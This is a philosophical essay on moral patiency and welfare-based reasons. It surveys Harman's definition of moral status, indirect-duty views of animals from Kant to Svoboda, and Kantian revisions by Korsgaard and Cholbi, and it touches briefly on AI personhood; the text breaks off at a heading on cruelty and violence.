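# Moral patiency and reasons grounded in what is good for the entity itself

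## What is it to treat something well for its own sake?

An entity has moral patiency, or is a moral patient, if others have reason to treat it in certain ways for its own sake, and not merely because someone else stands to gain or lose. Nearly everyone agrees that adult human beings are moral patients and that chairs are not. People agree much less about embryos, people who have permanently lost consciousness, fish, trees and whole ecosystems. Philosophers also disagree about what "for its own sake" means, and it is hard to decide which entities are moral patients without some view about that.

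The counterpart of a moral patient is a moral agent: a being that can act on moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. An ordinary adult is both. A newborn baby is a patient and not yet an agent, and most people would put dogs in the same position. Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, gave the usual explanation of why animals are not agents. Nobody can reason with a dog about its responsibilities, and a dog cannot make a promise or put off a fit of temper until later. Feinberg did not think that this shuts animals out of having rights, since babies cannot understand or claim their rights either, and courts enforce them all the same. (A few writers keep the term "moral patient" for beings that are not also agents, but the wider use is more common.)

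Philosophers also say that a moral patient has "moral status", "moral standing" or "moral considerability". These terms usually mean the same thing. Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum treat them as equivalent in *The Grounds of Moral Status*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Mogensen (2025) uses "standing" and "status" interchangeably in *Once More, Without Feeling*. "Considerability" is the least reliable of the three, because some writers mean only the highest grade of status by it, as Jaworska and Tannenbaum warned in the 2013 version of their entry.

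An entity's welfare is how well or badly things go for it, as opposed to how useful it is to its owners or users. A being that has a welfare is a welfare subject. Feinberg's example of a thing without a welfare is the Taj Mahal. Its custodians may have a duty to maintain it, and neglect would deprive people of something of great value. But on Feinberg's view, the custodians cannot help or hurt the building itself, and they do not maintain it for its own sake, because it has no good of its own.

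### Harman's definition

Harman (2003) gives one of the more exact definitions of moral status in *The Potentiality Problem*. She needed it to explain how a baby's potential to grow up can matter morally when, in her view, the same potential in an embryo that dies in its first week does not. She starts with harms and works back to the things that suffer them.

A harm to a thing *matters morally*, in Harman's sense, if there is a reason not to bring about the harmful event, and that reason exists simply because the event harms the thing and is bad for it. A thing has moral status if and only if harms to it matter in this way.

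Her example is a woman called Alice, who owns a car. We have reason not to break Alice's arm because a broken arm is bad for Alice. We also have reason not to smash her car, because that too would be bad for Alice, who would have to pay for the repair or go without. So Alice has moral status and the car lacks it, although a decent person would avoid damaging either. If Alice had just sold the car for scrap, the reason to spare it would mostly disappear, even though the car itself would be the same.

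Harman uses "simply" to mean that the badness for Alice is enough on its own to produce a reason against breaking her arm. There may be other reasons against it, such as her employer needing her at work, and this reason need not outweigh every reason in favor. The same idea appears in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021): harming a being that has moral status is always bad in at least one respect, so anyone who wants to justify the harm has to take that badness into account.

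Harman calls reasons of this kind "subject-generated reasons", where the subject is whoever suffers the harm. She introduces the term when she asks whether harms to babies matter more than harms to cats. Hurting a baby usually also hurts its parents, and hurting a cat may hurt its owner. These effects on other people are reasons not to cause the harm, but they are not subject-generated, and Harman sets them aside in her comparison. Subject-generated reasons are one kind of welfare-based reason, which is a reason to treat an entity in some way because that is good for it or because the alternative is bad for it.

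The definition alone does not settle which things have moral status. Harman thinks that a weed can be harmed, because lack of light is bad for it, but that this gives her no reason at all against putting a breakfast table on top of the weed in her backyard. To distinguish the weed from a baby, she uses a separate principle, that a living being has moral status if it is conscious at some point in its life.

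*The Ever Conscious View and the Contingency of Moral Status* (Harman 2020) offers a case for defining moral status through harms instead of saying that a moral patient is whatever we ought to take into account. A woman, again called Alice, has promised to have lunch with Betty, who needs calming down before a job interview. Alice then learns that she is in grave danger of creating a child who would suffer horribly for several months and die. She can prevent this only by seeing a doctor at lunchtime, so she breaks her promise. She plainly had a good reason, but because she acted on it, the child never exists, and we would not find the source of her reason by looking among the beings that have moral status. Harman concludes that we should ask first whether an act would harm anything, and then whether the thing harmed would have moral status.

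### The broader definition

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jaworska and Tannenbaum write that to have moral status is to matter morally for one's own sake, at least a little. This means that there are moral reasons or requirements, for the entity's sake, about how others treat it. The definition does not mention harm. They describe two ways of interpreting it. Utilitarians, who think that the best act is the one with the best total results for everyone's welfare, take it to mean that the entity's pleasures, pains and similar interests count toward the total. Others take it to mean that there are reasons to act for the entity's sake that come before any such total and may conflict with it. These may be reasons to promote its well-being or to have proper regard for something else about it, such as its autonomy.

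Suppose a man of sound mind refuses an operation that would give him ten more good years. His doctors could sedate him and operate anyway. Most people think there is a strong reason against doing this, and the reason seems to concern only him, even though the operation would be good for him. It is naturally described as a reason to defer to his authority over his own life whether or not he benefits, which makes it a respect-based reason. The encyclopedia definition clearly covers such a reason, but Harman's 2003 wording does not obviously do so.

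One could fit this in by saying that overruling the man is itself a harm to him, which the doctors would have to weigh against the ten years. Harman leans this way in a footnote, where she writes that it is bad for an adult to undergo treatment she would not consent to. Her later wording is looser. In the 2020 paper, she lists reasons not to harm a being with moral status separately from reasons not to wrong it. In *Loving Someone Whose Death Wouldn't Matter*, Harman (2024) describes moral status as counting morally for one's own sake, which is very close to the encyclopedia's phrase.

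The man in the hospital has moral status on either definition, because many other things would be bad for him. The two definitions pick out different moral patients only if some being with no welfare gives us respect-based reasons, or if something can matter for its own sake in yet another way. Mogensen thinks it plausible that being a welfare subject is enough for moral standing, but he denies that it is necessary.

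*Moral Status*, a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on bioethics, gives two definitions of moral status within a paragraph of each other. Under the first, X has moral status if moral agents have obligations about how they treat X, and have them for X's sake. Under the second, X must have interests, and moral agents' obligations about how they treat X must rest on those interests. David DeGrazia's 2003 definition, quoted in *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, is nearly identical to the second, except that the obligations need only rest "at least partly" on X's interests. The chapter moves from the first definition to the second by claiming that only beings with interests can have moral status, which it offers as plausible.

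That claim is substantive. It will look almost trivial to someone who thinks that acting for a thing's sake just is acting for its good, as Feinberg's remarks about the Taj Mahal suggest he did. Someone who thinks we can respect a being for its own sake without doing it any good will consider the claim false. Frances Kamm would add that a work of art can matter in its own right even though nobody can do anything for its sake. Whether welfare-based reasons are the whole of moral patiency, its core, or only one part depends on who is right about this claim.

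### The neighbour's dog

Suppose your neighbour is away and you have promised to keep an eye on her dog. The dog has been barking all afternoon, and you would like to kick it. You have at least five reasons not to.

| Reason not to kick the dog | Where the reason comes from | How to imagine it away |
|---|---|---|
| The kick would hurt the dog | The dog's own welfare | Only by changing the dog, for instance into one that feels nothing |
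| Your neighbour would be upset | Your neighbour's welfare | She never finds out |
| You might injure an animal that belongs to her | Your neighbour's property rights | The dog is a stray |
| You promised to look after it | Your neighbour's claim on you | You never promised, or she released you |
| You would become a more callous person | Your own character, and the people you deal with later | The kick leaves no mark on you |

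All but the first are third-party reasons, meaning they come from the good, the rights or the character of someone other than the dog. Regan (1985), in *The Case for Animal Rights*, described the view that only third-party reasons exist in such a case. On this view, if your neighbour kicks your dog, he wrongs you by upsetting you and damaging your property, but he no more wrongs the dog than he would wrong your car by smashing its windshield. Regan calls views of this kind "indirect duty views". On such views, people have duties *regarding* animals but no duties *to* them, a distinction Feinberg had already drawn with the example of rocks, buildings and lawns.

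The last column of the table tests whether a reason remains when we imagine each of the other parties gone. If your neighbour never finds out, she isn't distressed, but the dog's pain is as bad as before. If the dog is a stray, there is no property to damage and no promise to break. We need to remove the third-party reasons all together as well as one by one, because otherwise a defender of the indirect view can always point to one that is still there.

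Harman applies this test thoroughly to the claim that there are stronger reasons against harming babies than against harming cats. She supposes in turn that a baby has no family, that people take no interest in babies until they start to speak, that harming babies does not make anyone callous towards adults, and that babies grow from plant spores, so that no adult is responsible for their existence. She then combines most of these suppositions. In every case, she thinks, the reasons against harming babies remain stronger. *Moral Status* has a simpler version, in which someone beats an ownerless bird to death and can be sure that nobody else will ever know. The cruelty still seems wrong, even though it damages nobody's property and offends nobody's feelings.

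The bird case, as described, still includes one third party, the person doing the beating. He can't be removed from the case because someone has to do the beating, so ruling out effects on his character takes a further stipulation, such as that he will lose all memory of the event within the hour and be no different afterwards. Someone may still object that the beating *shows* callousness, whatever it leads to. But kicking a football just as hard doesn't show callousness. It is natural to think that kicking a dog is callous because the dog's pain is a reason against it and the kicker ignores that reason.

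Feinberg made a similar point about distress. The law professor Louis Schwartz had argued that laws against cruelty protect the feelings of animal lovers, and that the mistreated dog is not "the ultimate object of concern". Feinberg found this artificial. Animal lovers would themselves insist that the protection belongs to the animals, and their feelings would be hard to explain if they did not believe that animals deserve protection for their own sakes. This is a good argument about what animal lovers believe, but it does not show that they are right, since people can be upset because of a false belief. The neighbour's love for her dog does not make it a moral patient either. Harman thinks that love responds to something that was already a fitting object of love, and cannot give it moral status.

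The removal test will not persuade someone who thinks that no reason remains once the neighbour is removed; it only helps the rest of us see which reason we were relying on. It also has to be applied carefully, because a stray may be hungrier and lonelier than a dog with an owner, in which case removing the owner changes the dog's welfare too. And a reason can pass the test without being for the entity's own sake. Someone might think it would be wrong to burn a great painting, even if nobody would ever look at it again, because it is beautiful, without thinking that the painting is something to care for or respect in the way that a dog or a person is. So a reason for the entity's own sake has to meet two conditions: it remains when no one else is affected, and it comes from the entity as someone or something to be cared for or respected. In the dog's case, the remaining reason is welfare-based,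 because it is the dog's pain, which is bad for the dog, but a respect-based reason could also pass the test.

### Why duties and strong reasons are poor evidence of status

If you promise a friend to wash her car every Sunday, you have a duty to treat the car well, but the car is still not a moral patient. Inferring moral patiency from such a duty is an easier mistake to make with living beings, and Jaworska and Tannenbaum give several examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Their examples concern *full moral status*, which carries a very strong protection against killing and other interference, and which is the highest grade for those who think moral status comes in grades.

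Philosophers who doubt that newborn babies have full moral status may still object to treating them badly. Mary Anne Warren pointed out that allowing infanticide would deprive people who want to adopt. Feinberg suggested that if adults stopped being tender towards infants, the infants might grow up to mistreat the rest of us. Another argument is that society needs a simple, clear rule, such as "every human being has full moral status", because people would interpret a vaguer rule differently and some would exclude vulnerable adults who do have that status. These may all be good reasons to treat a baby *as if* it had full moral status, but, as Jaworska and Tannenbaum observe, none of them is a reason for the baby's sake, so they do not show that the baby has that status.

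Some contractualists, who think of morality as a set of terms that people could reasonably agree to, argue that parents could reasonably reject any agreement that left their children unprotected. The protection then depends on the parents' refusal, but the parents are demanding it for their children. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders and critics of this argument disagree about whether it gives reasons to protect children for their own sake.

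The strength of a reason is also a poor guide to how high a being's moral status is. A father has at least two reasons not to kill his own child. The child's moral status gives every moral agent a reason not to kill it, including, in Jaworska and Tannenbaum's example, an intelligent Martian. The father has another reason because the child is his. It may therefore be worse for him to kill his own child than a stranger's, even though the two children have the same moral status.

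The strength of a reason can also vary with how much is at stake for the being itself. Suppose you can save either a woman or a rabbit from death. Jeff McMahan and Peter Singer both hold, on different grounds, that death is very bad for an ordinary adult and not very bad for most animals. If that is correct, the reason to save the woman is far stronger, and how much more she would lose could explain this even if she and the rabbit had the same moral status. Harman denies that moral status has degrees. McMahan thinks the woman has the higher status, but he needs other arguments to show it.

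## Can our duties to animals rest entirely on the interests of people?

Only one of the five reasons not to kick the neighbour's dog was about what is good for the dog. Some philosophers deny that there is any such reason. They agree that kicking the dog is wrong, and they may support strict rules on how we treat animals, but they think the reasons all concern people: the dog's owner, the public, or the person who kicks it.

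According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animals and Ethics*, Thomas Aquinas held in the thirteenth century that only rational beings deserve concern for their own sakes. He thought that animals cannot direct their own actions and are therefore instruments for beings that can. René Descartes gave another reason for the same conclusion, arguing that animals are automata without consciousness. If he was right, animals do not suffer, so there is no suffering to take into account.

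Most of the modern debate is about Immanuel Kant's version. Cholbi (2014), in *A Direct Kantian Duty to Animals*, points out that Kant accepted that animals feel pleasure and pain and that their lives can go well or badly. His practical advice was humane, and Korsgaard (2013), in *Kantian Ethics, Animals, and the Law*, lists Kant's main rules. People should not kill animals for sport, and when they must kill them, they should do it quickly and painlessly. They should not carry out painful experiments from mere curiosity or when another method would do. They should not make an animal work harder than they would work themselves, and owners should pay for a comfortable retirement for animals too old to work. Few of Kant's critics object to these rules, but they reject his claim that we owe this treatment only to ourselves and not to the animals.

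### Kant's argument

In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (6:442–443 in the standard German edition), Kant holds that if I have a duty *to* you, your will morally constrains me. If I owe you money, for example, you can insist that I pay or release me from the debt. Kant thinks that only a person can constrain anyone in this way, and by a person he means a being with a rational will, one that can act on principles and not just on its desires. In his view, animals have desires but no rational will, so they cannot bind us. He concludes that, as far as reason can tell, a human being has duties only to human beings, himself included.

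Most dog owners feel sure that they ought to look after their dogs. Kant agrees that they ought to, but he thinks they mistake a duty *with regard to* the dog for a duty *to* the dog. The mistake is easy to make because the duty concerns the dog and the dog benefits from it.

Kant bases the duty to be kind to animals on a person's duty to look after his own moral character. He argues first that someone who destroys beautiful things in nature for no reason, such as crystals and plants, weakens his capacity to love something without wanting to use it. Kant thinks this capacity is not moral in itself but prepares the way for morality. He considers a person's cruelty to animals worse, because it "dulls his shared feeling of their suffering" and so weakens a natural disposition that is very useful in dealing with other people. Even gratitude to an old horse or dog for its long service is, in Kant's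 view, something a person owes to himself.

Sympathy therefore makes it easier to do one's duty, but it does not make kindness right. Kant thought that a man with a cold temperament could still help others because it was his duty. He also seems to assume that people cannot harden themselves towards animals and remain sympathetic towards one another.

Kant's best-known example, in which a man shoots his dog because it can no longer work, comes from the *Lectures on Ethics*, which are students' notes from his courses. In the passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals*, Kant denies that the man fails in a duty to the dog, "for the dog cannot judge", but says that he damages in himself the humanity he ought to show to mankind. Elsewhere, the notes describe our duties towards animals as indirect duties towards humanity, which does not quite match the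 published book. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, suspects that Kant actually called them direct duties to oneself and that the student's wording was loose.

Timmermann uses an example to explain what makes a duty indirect. If I owe you money and can repay you only by cheque, I have to write a cheque. But there is nothing morally good about writing cheques as such, and if I also had cash, I could repay you with that instead. For Kant, treating a dog decently is likewise a means, in this case of looking after one's own moral health. Kant also speaks of indirect duties to acquire wealth and to promote one's own happiness, because he thinks these make it easier to act rightly. Timmermann concludes that indirect duties are "duties" only in a manner of speaking.

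### Two readings of the argument

On the usual reading of Kant, cruelty to animals is bad because it makes a person more likely to mistreat people later. Svoboda, in *A Reconsideration of Indirect Duties Regarding Non-Human Organisms*, argues that this would not give us a duty to avoid cruelty. Kant's cold-hearted man fulfils his duties to other people without any sympathy, so someone who loses their sympathy becomes more likely to fail in those duties but has not yet failed in them. On this reading, Kant would only be advising people against cruelty, as one might advise a recovering alcoholic not to work in a bar because taking the job would be unwise, though not in itself wrong.

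Kant's language is stronger than that. He writes that a person has a duty to refrain from cruelty, that painful experiments for the sake of mere speculation "are to be abhorred", and, in the lectures, that tormenting animals is "demeaning to ourselves". Svoboda therefore prefers to read Kant as saying that cruelty itself violates a duty to oneself, even if the cruel person never goes on to harm another human being. Kant thought that everyone has a duty to work towards their own moral perfection, which includes developing virtues such as benevolence. Nobody can seriously pursue that aim while doing things that make them less benevolent.

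The difference shows up when a castaway tortures a seabird on an island she will never leave. Her cruelty does not matter if cruelty is bad only because it leads to the mistreatment of people, but if she has a duty to protect her own character, she has violated it.

The second reading still includes a causal claim, because Kant's stated complaint is that cruelty dulls the cruel person's sympathy. That could be false of someone who has already lost all sympathy, or who will die within the hour. The word "demeaning" also suggests that cruelty may be unworthy of a rational being whether or not it changes her. Kant's text gives some support to all of these ideas, and he may not have seen any need to choose between them, since he believed that cruelty does harden people.

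### Contracts, character and roles

Some contractualists also hold an indirect view, but without accepting Kant's theory of the rational will. In John Rawls's version of contractualism, which he intended as an account of justice, people choose the rules of their society without knowing who they will turn out to be, so nobody can rig the rules in their own favor. The philosopher Peter Carruthers extends this to morality as a whole in *The Animals Issue* (1992). The people choosing the rules look after their own interests and know they are not animals. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they therefore have no reason to choose rules that protect animals directly.

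Animals still get some protection, because the contracting parties own them and care about them, just as the neighbour owned and cared about her dog. Carruthers also says that torturing a cat for fun is wrong even if no animal lover ever hears of it, because it is cruel and shows an indifference to suffering that may also affect how the person treats other rational agents. Here his contractualism relies on much the same claim about character as Kant's argument does. It also depends heavily on what the parties know. If they did not know what species they would belong to, self-interest would lead them to protect animals too.

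Svoboda himself bases these duties on human character. He keeps the duty to cultivate one's virtues and adds the principle that anyone who knowingly causes unnecessary harm to a non-human organism weakens a virtue, develops a vice, or both. A harm is unnecessary if its purpose is trivial, or if some reasonable and less harmful means would achieve the same purpose. Inflicting needless pain on animals makes a person less benevolent, and destroying plants for amusement makes a person less humble. The duty can also require positive action. A man who abandons a dog after its years of service does wrong, because someone with the right virtues would look after it.

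*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) looks instead at the role that an entity plays in people's lives. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer because doing so is useful. One example is the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017. The law recognizes the river as an ancestor of the local Māori people, who have a duty to care for it because it has shaped their lives and identity. This recognition involves no claim that the river is conscious. In two hypothetical cases, a family spends decades talking to an AI system trained on the diaries and messages of its late matriarch, and a small community has an AI "elder" that keeps its history and teaches its children. The descendants might come to believe that they have a duty to care for these systems. The paper also applies Kant's argument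 about animals to AI, but it recommends that policy aim to reduce conflict between people rather than address the supposed feelings of machines. Its reasons are therefore third-party reasons, although people who regard a river as a living ancestor may well think that they care for it for its own sake.

### Is the agent's character the right reason?

Many people think it misses the point to tell someone that she shouldn't set fire to a cat because it would be bad for her character. Peter Singer accepts that kindness to animals and kindness to people may often go together, but he calls it "a thoroughly speciesist position" to say that this is the real reason for being kind to animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a human example, in which a person who whips a severely brain-damaged child wrongs the child, beyond any disrespect he shows for humanity in general. If the child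 has no rational will, Kant's premises seem to imply that we have duties only *regarding* her, not *to* her, just as with the cat.

Svoboda considers the objection that, on his view, people would be kind to animals for selfish reasons. He replies that nobody can become benevolent in a selfish way. Someone who sets out to be a good friend but ignores his friend's needs has missed the point of friendship. Similarly, someone who tends an injured bird while thinking only about her own moral progress is not becoming more benevolent, because benevolence requires sincere concern for the bird. So the duty to improve oneself requires caring about animals.

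This is a good answer to the charge of selfishness, but it reintroduces the animal's welfare. If I am sincerely concerned about the bird, I treat its broken wing as a reason to help it. If the broken wing really is such a reason, then there is a welfare-based reason to help, and the bird is a moral patient. If it is not, then I can become virtuous only by treating as a reason something that isn't one. That is possible, since an attitude that does not fit the facts can be useful. A nervous speaker, for example, may do better if she believes the whole audience is on her side. But few people who admire benevolence towards animals think of it as a useful mistake.

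Timmermann avoids the problem by separating whom we owe a duty to from what gives us the reason for it. If you have agreed to look after a friend's child, you owe this to your friend, but you have to attend to the child's needs. Kant's duty of truthfulness is similar. Being truthful normally requires another person, but Kant thought that I owe truthfulness primarily to myself. Timmermann thinks that our duty to treat animals well could likewise be a duty to ourselves, while the pain we deliberately inflict on an animal has direct moral weight. He admits that the comparison with the child is imperfect, partly because you volunteered to look after the child and nobody volunteers for their duties about animals.

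Timmermann's view preserves Kant's claim about whom we owe the duty to but gives up his explanation of why we have it. For Timmermann, the basic reason not to hurt a dog is the dog's pain. He keeps the argument about hardening as a secondary consideration, and he thinks that analogies with human relationships can still explain why killing an old dog after ten years of faithful service is ungrateful as well as cruel. So a person can hold, as Timmermann does, that all our duties about animals are indirect without holding that all our reasons are third-party reasons.

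### Cruelty that costs people nothing

Sebo (2005), in *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Moral Duties to Animals*, argues that if animals matter only because people care about them, tearing off a kitten's head is no worse than tearing off a teddy bear's. Both would be wrong because they upset someone, and neither would be wrong for that reason if nobody cared about the kitten or the bear. Sebo grants that Kant has another reason to spare the kitten, because violence against animals may make us more violent towards people. But that reason also depends on facts about people, since it applies only if hurting kittens hardens us.

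It is not obvious why cruelty to animals should lead to the mistreatment of people. Robert Nozick asked why there would be any "moral spillover" if it were perfectly all right to do anything to animals. A person who understood that animals do not matter could keep the line between animals and people clearly in mind, and then killing animals need not brutalize him any more than chopping wood. Svoboda describes such a person, the "principled anthropocentrist", who has trained himself to see harm to animals as morally irrelevant and tortures kittens for fun without becoming any less considerate towards people. If the only reason against cruelty to animals is that it leads to the mistreatment of people, this man has no moral reason to stop.

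The philosopher Allen Wood imagines that, by a quirk of human psychology, torturing animals made us much kinder to people, perhaps by releasing our aggression. Kant's argument would then seem to make it a duty to torture puppies and kittens. Timmermann reports the example and responds that people who mistreat animals are in fact more likely to treat other people badly too. Whether cruelty does spread in this way is a question for psychologists and criminologists. But even if it does, as Kant thought, Wood's example shows that Kant's argument would make the wrongness of torturing kittens depend on a fact that could have been otherwise.

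Svoboda replies that the principled anthropocentrist does have a reason to stop, because anyone who knowingly inflicts unnecessary harm, as he does, damages their own virtue. But it is hard to say which virtue he damages. His benevolence towards people is as strong as ever, by stipulation, and he never had any towards kittens. He certainly lacks a trait that most of us admire, but we need an explanation of why caring about kittens is a virtue if nothing that happens to them is a reason for anything. Without one, Svoboda is assuming that harming kittens damages a person's virtue, which is the point in dispute.

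Someone who holds an indirect view could accept that torturing a cat in such a case would not be wrong. He could add that our intuitions developed in a world where cruelty is usually a bad sign, and that we should not trust them about people like the principled anthropocentrist. This position is consistent, and no example will refute it. But he would have to give up one of people's firmest convictions about animals just to keep the theory.

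### How much protection does the view give?

Critics also say that indirect duties are too weak. Svoboda has a strong reply about what these duties demand. His prohibition on unnecessary harm may well require many of us to become vegetarians or vegans, because we could feed ourselves properly in less harmful ways. He also denies that our duties to other people will constantly override the prohibition, because it comes from a duty to oneself, which he thinks is as important as any other kind of duty.

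This view gives a poor measure of how bad an act is. If the reason against harming animals is the damage to one's character, the reason should be stronger when that damage is greater, and this need not match the harm to the animals. Suppose a farmer keeps a hundred hens in terrible conditions, and the owner of a company keeps a million in the same conditions. The owner has never seen her hens and rarely thinks about them. She causes far more suffering than the farmer, but there is no reason to think her character is damaged ten thousand times as much. It may be damaged less, since she doesn't have to harden herself to the sight of the hens.

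Plants raise a similar difficulty. Harman was happy to cover her weed with a breakfast table, though it could have survived if she had put the table a yard to the left. By Svoboda's definition, she knowingly caused an unnecessary harm, just as if she had trodden on a cat she could easily have avoided. We would naturally say that the cat's case is much worse because the cat feels pain, but then we are counting the pain itself. Someone who holds that only character matters has to say instead that treading on cats is worse for us than crushing weeds, and then explain why.

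Timmermann also notes that if we owe our duties about animals only to ourselves, it isn't clear what right the state has to enforce them. Many countries punish people for cruelty to animals, though most do not punish people for neglecting their own moral development.

### Can cruelty be a vice if suffering is no reason?

Kant and Carruthers both have to explain why cruelty to animals is a moral fault without appealing to any reason that comes from the animal. Cholbi thinks they have the explanation backwards. In his view, disregarding an animal's welfare misuses our moral agency because it wrongs the animal, whereas Kant would have to say that it is wrong because it misuses our agency.

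Kicking a football is not callous, and if a cat's suffering gave us no reason to act, it is hard to see why indifference to that suffering would be a fault either.

One might reply that people can be cruel even when they have no victim. Suppose a man enjoys torturing what he believes is a cat, but it is a lifelike machine that feels nothing. Most of us would call him cruel because he thinks he is causing pain and isn't put off by it. In judging him this way, we assume that pain, if there were any, would be a reason to stop. So the example shows that cruelty does not need an actual victim, but not that it would be a vice if suffering were never a reason to stop.

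Kant's remark about crystals is more helpful to the indirect view. Nothing is good or bad for a crystal, but there still seems to be something wrong with a person who smashes beautiful crystals for fun. Perhaps cruelty to animals is a fault of the same kind. But the obvious explanation of this person's fault is that he fails to appreciate the crystals' beauty, which is a feature of the crystals. By analogy, the cruel person would be failing to appreciate a feature of the animal.

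A more promising idea is that compassion is valuable because it benefits people, and that it works properly only if it responds to every sign of suffering. A night watchman who falls asleep is a bad watchman even if no burglar comes. Similarly, someone who ignores an animal's cries is damaging a capacity that people depend on. This explains how cruelty to animals could be a vice even if animal suffering were not in itself a reason to act. But a watchman who knew in advance which nights would be quiet could sleep through them without letting anyone down. The principled anthropocentrist is in that position, because he knows exactly when he can safely suppress his compassion. So on the indirect view, cruelty can be a vice only for people who cannot control their sympathies as well as he can.

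### Kantians who bring the animal back in

Several philosophers who mostly agree with Kant have tried to show that animals themselves can give us moral reasons. In a 1998 paper, Wood keeps Kant's idea that rational nature is what ultimately deserves respect, but drops the assumption that we can respect it only in persons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that we should also respect beings that have rational nature potentially, that once had it, or that have parts of it or some of the conditions for it, which he calls its "infrastructure". An animal that has desires and feels pain has some of this infrastructure, so it can matter directly.

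Timmermann objects that the link between reason and animal life is accidental. On Kant's view, there could be purely rational beings, such as angels, with no animal nature. We need our bodies to reason, but it doesn't follow that a body like ours deserves respect in a creature that will never reason. Wood's account of why an animal's pain matters is also odd. If a dog hurts its paw, we seem to have a reason to help because its paw hurts, and that reason would be no weaker if the capacity for pain had nothing to do with the capacity for reason.

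Sebo argues that Kantians must give animal nature direct importance if they want to protect human beings. If reason is the only thing that matters for its own sake, he says, then our direct duties to one another protect only our capacity to reason. Chopping off your head would be directly wrong, because you need your brain to think, but chopping off your arm would not. Surgeons would have a direct duty not to anaesthetize their patients, since anaesthesia suspends reason, but only an indirect duty not to amputate their patients' limbs against their will. Sebo considers this absurd and concludes that our animal nature has direct moral importance, and that we cannot consistently deny this importance to other animals.

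Kantians have a better answer than this argument allows. On Korsgaard's interpretation, respecting people as rational beings means respecting their choices, and the patient has chosen the anaesthetic and refused the amputation. That explains why we may not hurt people against their will, but not what entitles people to treat their own pain as worth avoiding when they choose. Korsgaard brings animals into her account at this point.

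Korsgaard's argument starts from what we do when we choose something. A rational being has to regard its aim as worth pursuing, not just want it. Korsgaard follows Kant in thinking that if my aim really is worth pursuing, then everyone has some reason to help me achieve it, or at least not to get in my way. But most of the things I pursue are just things I want and that are good *for me*. If I treat them as good absolutely, this can only be because I take myself to be important, so that what matters to me matters absolutely. I have to claim this standing for myself to choose anything at all.

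Kant assumed that I claim moral standing as a rational being whose choices are laws for others. Korsgaard thinks this account is incomplete, and she uses the example of a vegetable garden to show why. Once I have decided to grow vegetables, I have to weed the garden whether or not I feel like it, and in doing so I respect my own decision. But respect for that decision can't have been my reason for making it, because I hadn't made it yet. My only reason was that a garden would be good for me. So I claimed standing as a being for whom things can be good or bad. Food, comfort and freedom from pain are good for me because I am an animal, and things can be good or bad for other animals too. Other animals cannot make the claim, because they do not have to justify their choices, but Korsgaard sees no reason why a claim that only rational beings make should be made only on behalf of rational beings.

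A stricter Kantian can resist this last step by saying that my pain matters because it is the pain of a rational being, and that I claim no more than that when I try to avoid it. Korsgaard replies that the argument doesn't require this restriction, and that it is "more natural" to include every being for whom things can be good or bad. This reply doesn't show that we must include them. But the stricter Kantian still has to explain why my toothache should matter because I can reason, when my ability to reason isn't what makes it hurt.

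The 2013 argument also avoids some of the objections to Korsgaard's earlier work. *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) connected pain with a threat to an animal's identity and argued that animals are laws to themselves because they naturally preserve that identity. Timmermann objected that a clever torturer can cause pain without doing any damage, and that one could also say a rubber ball preserves its identity, since it always returns to its shape. The later argument relies on what is good or bad for an animal and needs no claim about its identity.

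Cholbi instead revises Kant's list of goods. For Kant, only a good will is good unconditionally, and everything else is good only if it stands in the right relation to a good will. Courage is bad in a murderer, and even happiness is not good in a wicked person. Cholbi thinks animal welfare is neither good unconditionally in Kant's sense nor good on condition of a good will. When a cheetah hunts gazelles and defends its territory, its life goes well, and this is good no matter what any rational being wills. Because animal welfare is worth choosing for its own sake, it can be the basis of a direct duty.

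The duty is imperfect, so we must adopt animal welfare as one of our aims but need not promote it at every opportunity. It also allows trade-offs that Kantians would forbid for people. We may sterilize animals, put them down when they are suffering, or cull a predator to protect its prey, if this is better for animal welfare overall. In Kant's terms, animal welfare has a price, while rational beings have a dignity that puts them beyond any price. Cholbi uses this distinction to explain why a hiker may shoot a bear that is attacking a child, although the bear's welfare matters in its own right.

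Cholbi admits that he has no positive argument that we must respond to the value of animal welfare. If someone agrees that animal welfare is good but asks why he should care, Cholbi can reply only that the question makes sense only to a Kantian who clings to a dogma. It is also unclear whether the duty is owed to animals. If we may sacrifice one animal's welfare whenever that produces more welfare in others, the duty looks more like one to promote welfare in general. Cholbi answers that a duty can be owed to a particular animal even if other considerations override it, and that if we neglect animal welfare, there is nobody else we could be wronging. The first point is correct, but the second assumes that every failure of duty wrongs someone, which a defender of impersonal duties would deny.

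## Does cruelty to animals make people crueller to one another?

Kant believed that cruelty to animals dulls people's sympathy and makes them treat one another worse. If that is the only reason such cruelty is wrong, then whether it is wrong depends on whether Kant was right. We can't find out just by counting how many violent people have also been cruel to animals.

Suppose a man's heavy drinking and terrible temper lead him to kick his dog and hit his son. If many men were like him, cruelty to dogs would go together with violence towards children even if neither affected the other, and taking away the dogs would not help the children. The indirect view needs the stronger claim that mistreating animals makes a person more likely to mistreat people.

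No ethics committee would allow an experiment that randomly assigned people to torment animals. The best alternative is to follow children for years and see whether those who were cruel to animals became more violent than others who had been just as aggressive and came from similar homes. Researchers could also study the effects of an outside change, such as a law that closes slaughterhouses. Much of the existing research does neither. *Intentional Cruelty vs Neglect* notes that it often relies on whoever is available in prisons, schools or clinics, or on a short period in a single place.

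Criminologists call the causal claim the "violence graduation hypothesis". In its usual form, it holds that cruelty to animals comes before violence towards people and leads to that violence in particular, not to crime in general. The main rival, the "deviance generalization hypothesis", holds that cruelty to animals is one of many things that people prone to breaking rules are more likely to do. John Macdonald proposed in 1963 that attacks on small animals, along with fire-setting and bed-wetting, were warning signs of extreme cruelty to people. A few years later, he compared violent and nonviolent psychiatric patients but could not confirm that the violent ones were more likely to have abused animals.

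### People with a history of animal abuse

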